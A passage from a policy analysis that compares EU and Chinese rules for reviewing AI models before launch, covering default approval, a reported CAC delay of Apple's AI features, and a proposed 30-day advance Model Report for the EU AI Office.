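| Published weights | Covered if the model poses systemic risk, but copies are out of reach | Publication alone appears to fall outside the filing rules |
| Internal use | Disputed before a model is on the market | Outside the filing rules |

Results differ between the EU and China more because of the default than because of the size of the penalties. Under the EU's rules, the developer may launch unless officials act. To stop a launch, the AI Office has to find the danger, collect evidence and get a decision before a date that the developer chose. In China, the developer has to wait until officials finish their review.

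The Chinese default makes it easy for officials to delay a launch, but it also creates the problems that opponents of a veto expect. Officials have no final deadline and need not show that a chatbot is dangerous. In June 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the CAC was holding up AI features that Apple had developed with Alibaba for Chinese iPhones, because of the trade dispute with the United States. If the report is correct, China was using a review meant to control content as a bargaining tool in a dispute over tariffs.

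Europe could get some of the benefit without copying that system. The Code could require developers to submit the Model Report 30 days before launch, and the AI Office could use those days to run its own tests. The developer could still launch after the 30 days, so the office would have to be ready to issue an interim order if it found a serious problem. With 36 evaluators and several developers releasing models in the same month, the office would often have to choose which reports to read first.
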